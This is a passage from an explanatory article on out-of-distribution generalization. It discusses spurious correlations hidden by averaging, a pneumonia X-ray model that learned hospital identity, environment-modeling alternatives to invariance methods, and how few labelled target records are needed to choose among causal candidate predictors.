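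This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks as tests of invariance methods, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to use such a method. A benchmark that guarantees a reversal will favour methods designed for reversals, while the decision depends on how often reversals occur in practice.

Some evidence suggests that these reversals are more common than average scores indicate. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of related examples on which higher accuracy in the training environment goes with lower accuracy in the new one. They found such groups on several benchmarks and report that some contain more than half of the test set. A search like this will find a few reversals by chance, but chance does not easily explain groups that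 large. A model can therefore improve on average while getting worse for a recognisable part of the population.

### A pneumonia detector at a third hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

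Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but about 1% of those from the NIH. The images also differed in ways unrelated to disease, and a network could classify them by source almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data, but would not have helped predict pneumonia at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then selected X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common at both training hospitals or ten times as common at one. The tenfold difference raised the score at the training hospitals but not at Indiana.

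Ordinary validation on the pooled records gave the network a higher score for recognising the hospital. An analyst can remove much of that advantage by scoring each hospital separately, because recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it. This requires only a record of where each X-ray came from. Separate scoring doesn't protect against a shortcut that works within both hospitals but fails at a third, such as one based on which portable scanner the sickest patients get.

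Invariance methods have a further difficulty when the environment changes the target directly. For example, Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that hospitals may use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. Their alternative learns one network that all the hospitals share and gives each hospital its own adjustment, drawn from a normal distribution. For a new hospital, the model averages over the possible adjustments. The method aims for good average performance in new environments rather than protection against the worst one, and Slavutsky and Blei report better results than invariance methods on a range of tasks.

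The model assumes that a hospital's adjustment is unrelated to what its images look like. The pneumonia data badly violate this assumption. If the images reveal which hospital they came from, the shared network can learn the difference in disease rates itself, leaving none of it for the adjustments to capture.

### A few labelled records from the new environment

A hospital can usually label some of its own cases before adopting a model. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask whether causal knowledge still helps when such labels are available. They give two reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks: the available environments usually don't identify the invariant predictors, and even when they do, those predictors may be inaccurate in the target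 environment.

They study linear regression with many records from an old environment and few from a new one. In one of their examples, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new patients have a different range of skin tones, which changes one symptom. The doctor doesn't know whether the other symptom has changed, so the model could use the causes alone or the causes plus the second symptom. The doctor fits both versions on the old data and uses the new records only to choose between them.

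Kostin and colleagues prove that reliably picking the best candidate takes roughly log(K)/Δ new records, where K is the number of candidates and Δ is the difference in error between the best and the next best. No procedure can do it with far fewer. The result requires plenty of old data and some limit on how much the distribution of the predictors has changed.

Ordinary cross-validation on the new records may need many more of them, a number proportional to 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.05 would take about 20 records with their procedure and 400 with cross-validation. Their procedure needs fewer records because it combines the candidates' predictions and repeatedly rules out candidates that do clearly worse than the combination.

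The benefit is greatest after a large shift, because the candidates' errors then differ more. When the difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error. But in that case the analyst may do no better than by ignoring the causal knowledge and fitting a regression to the new records alone.
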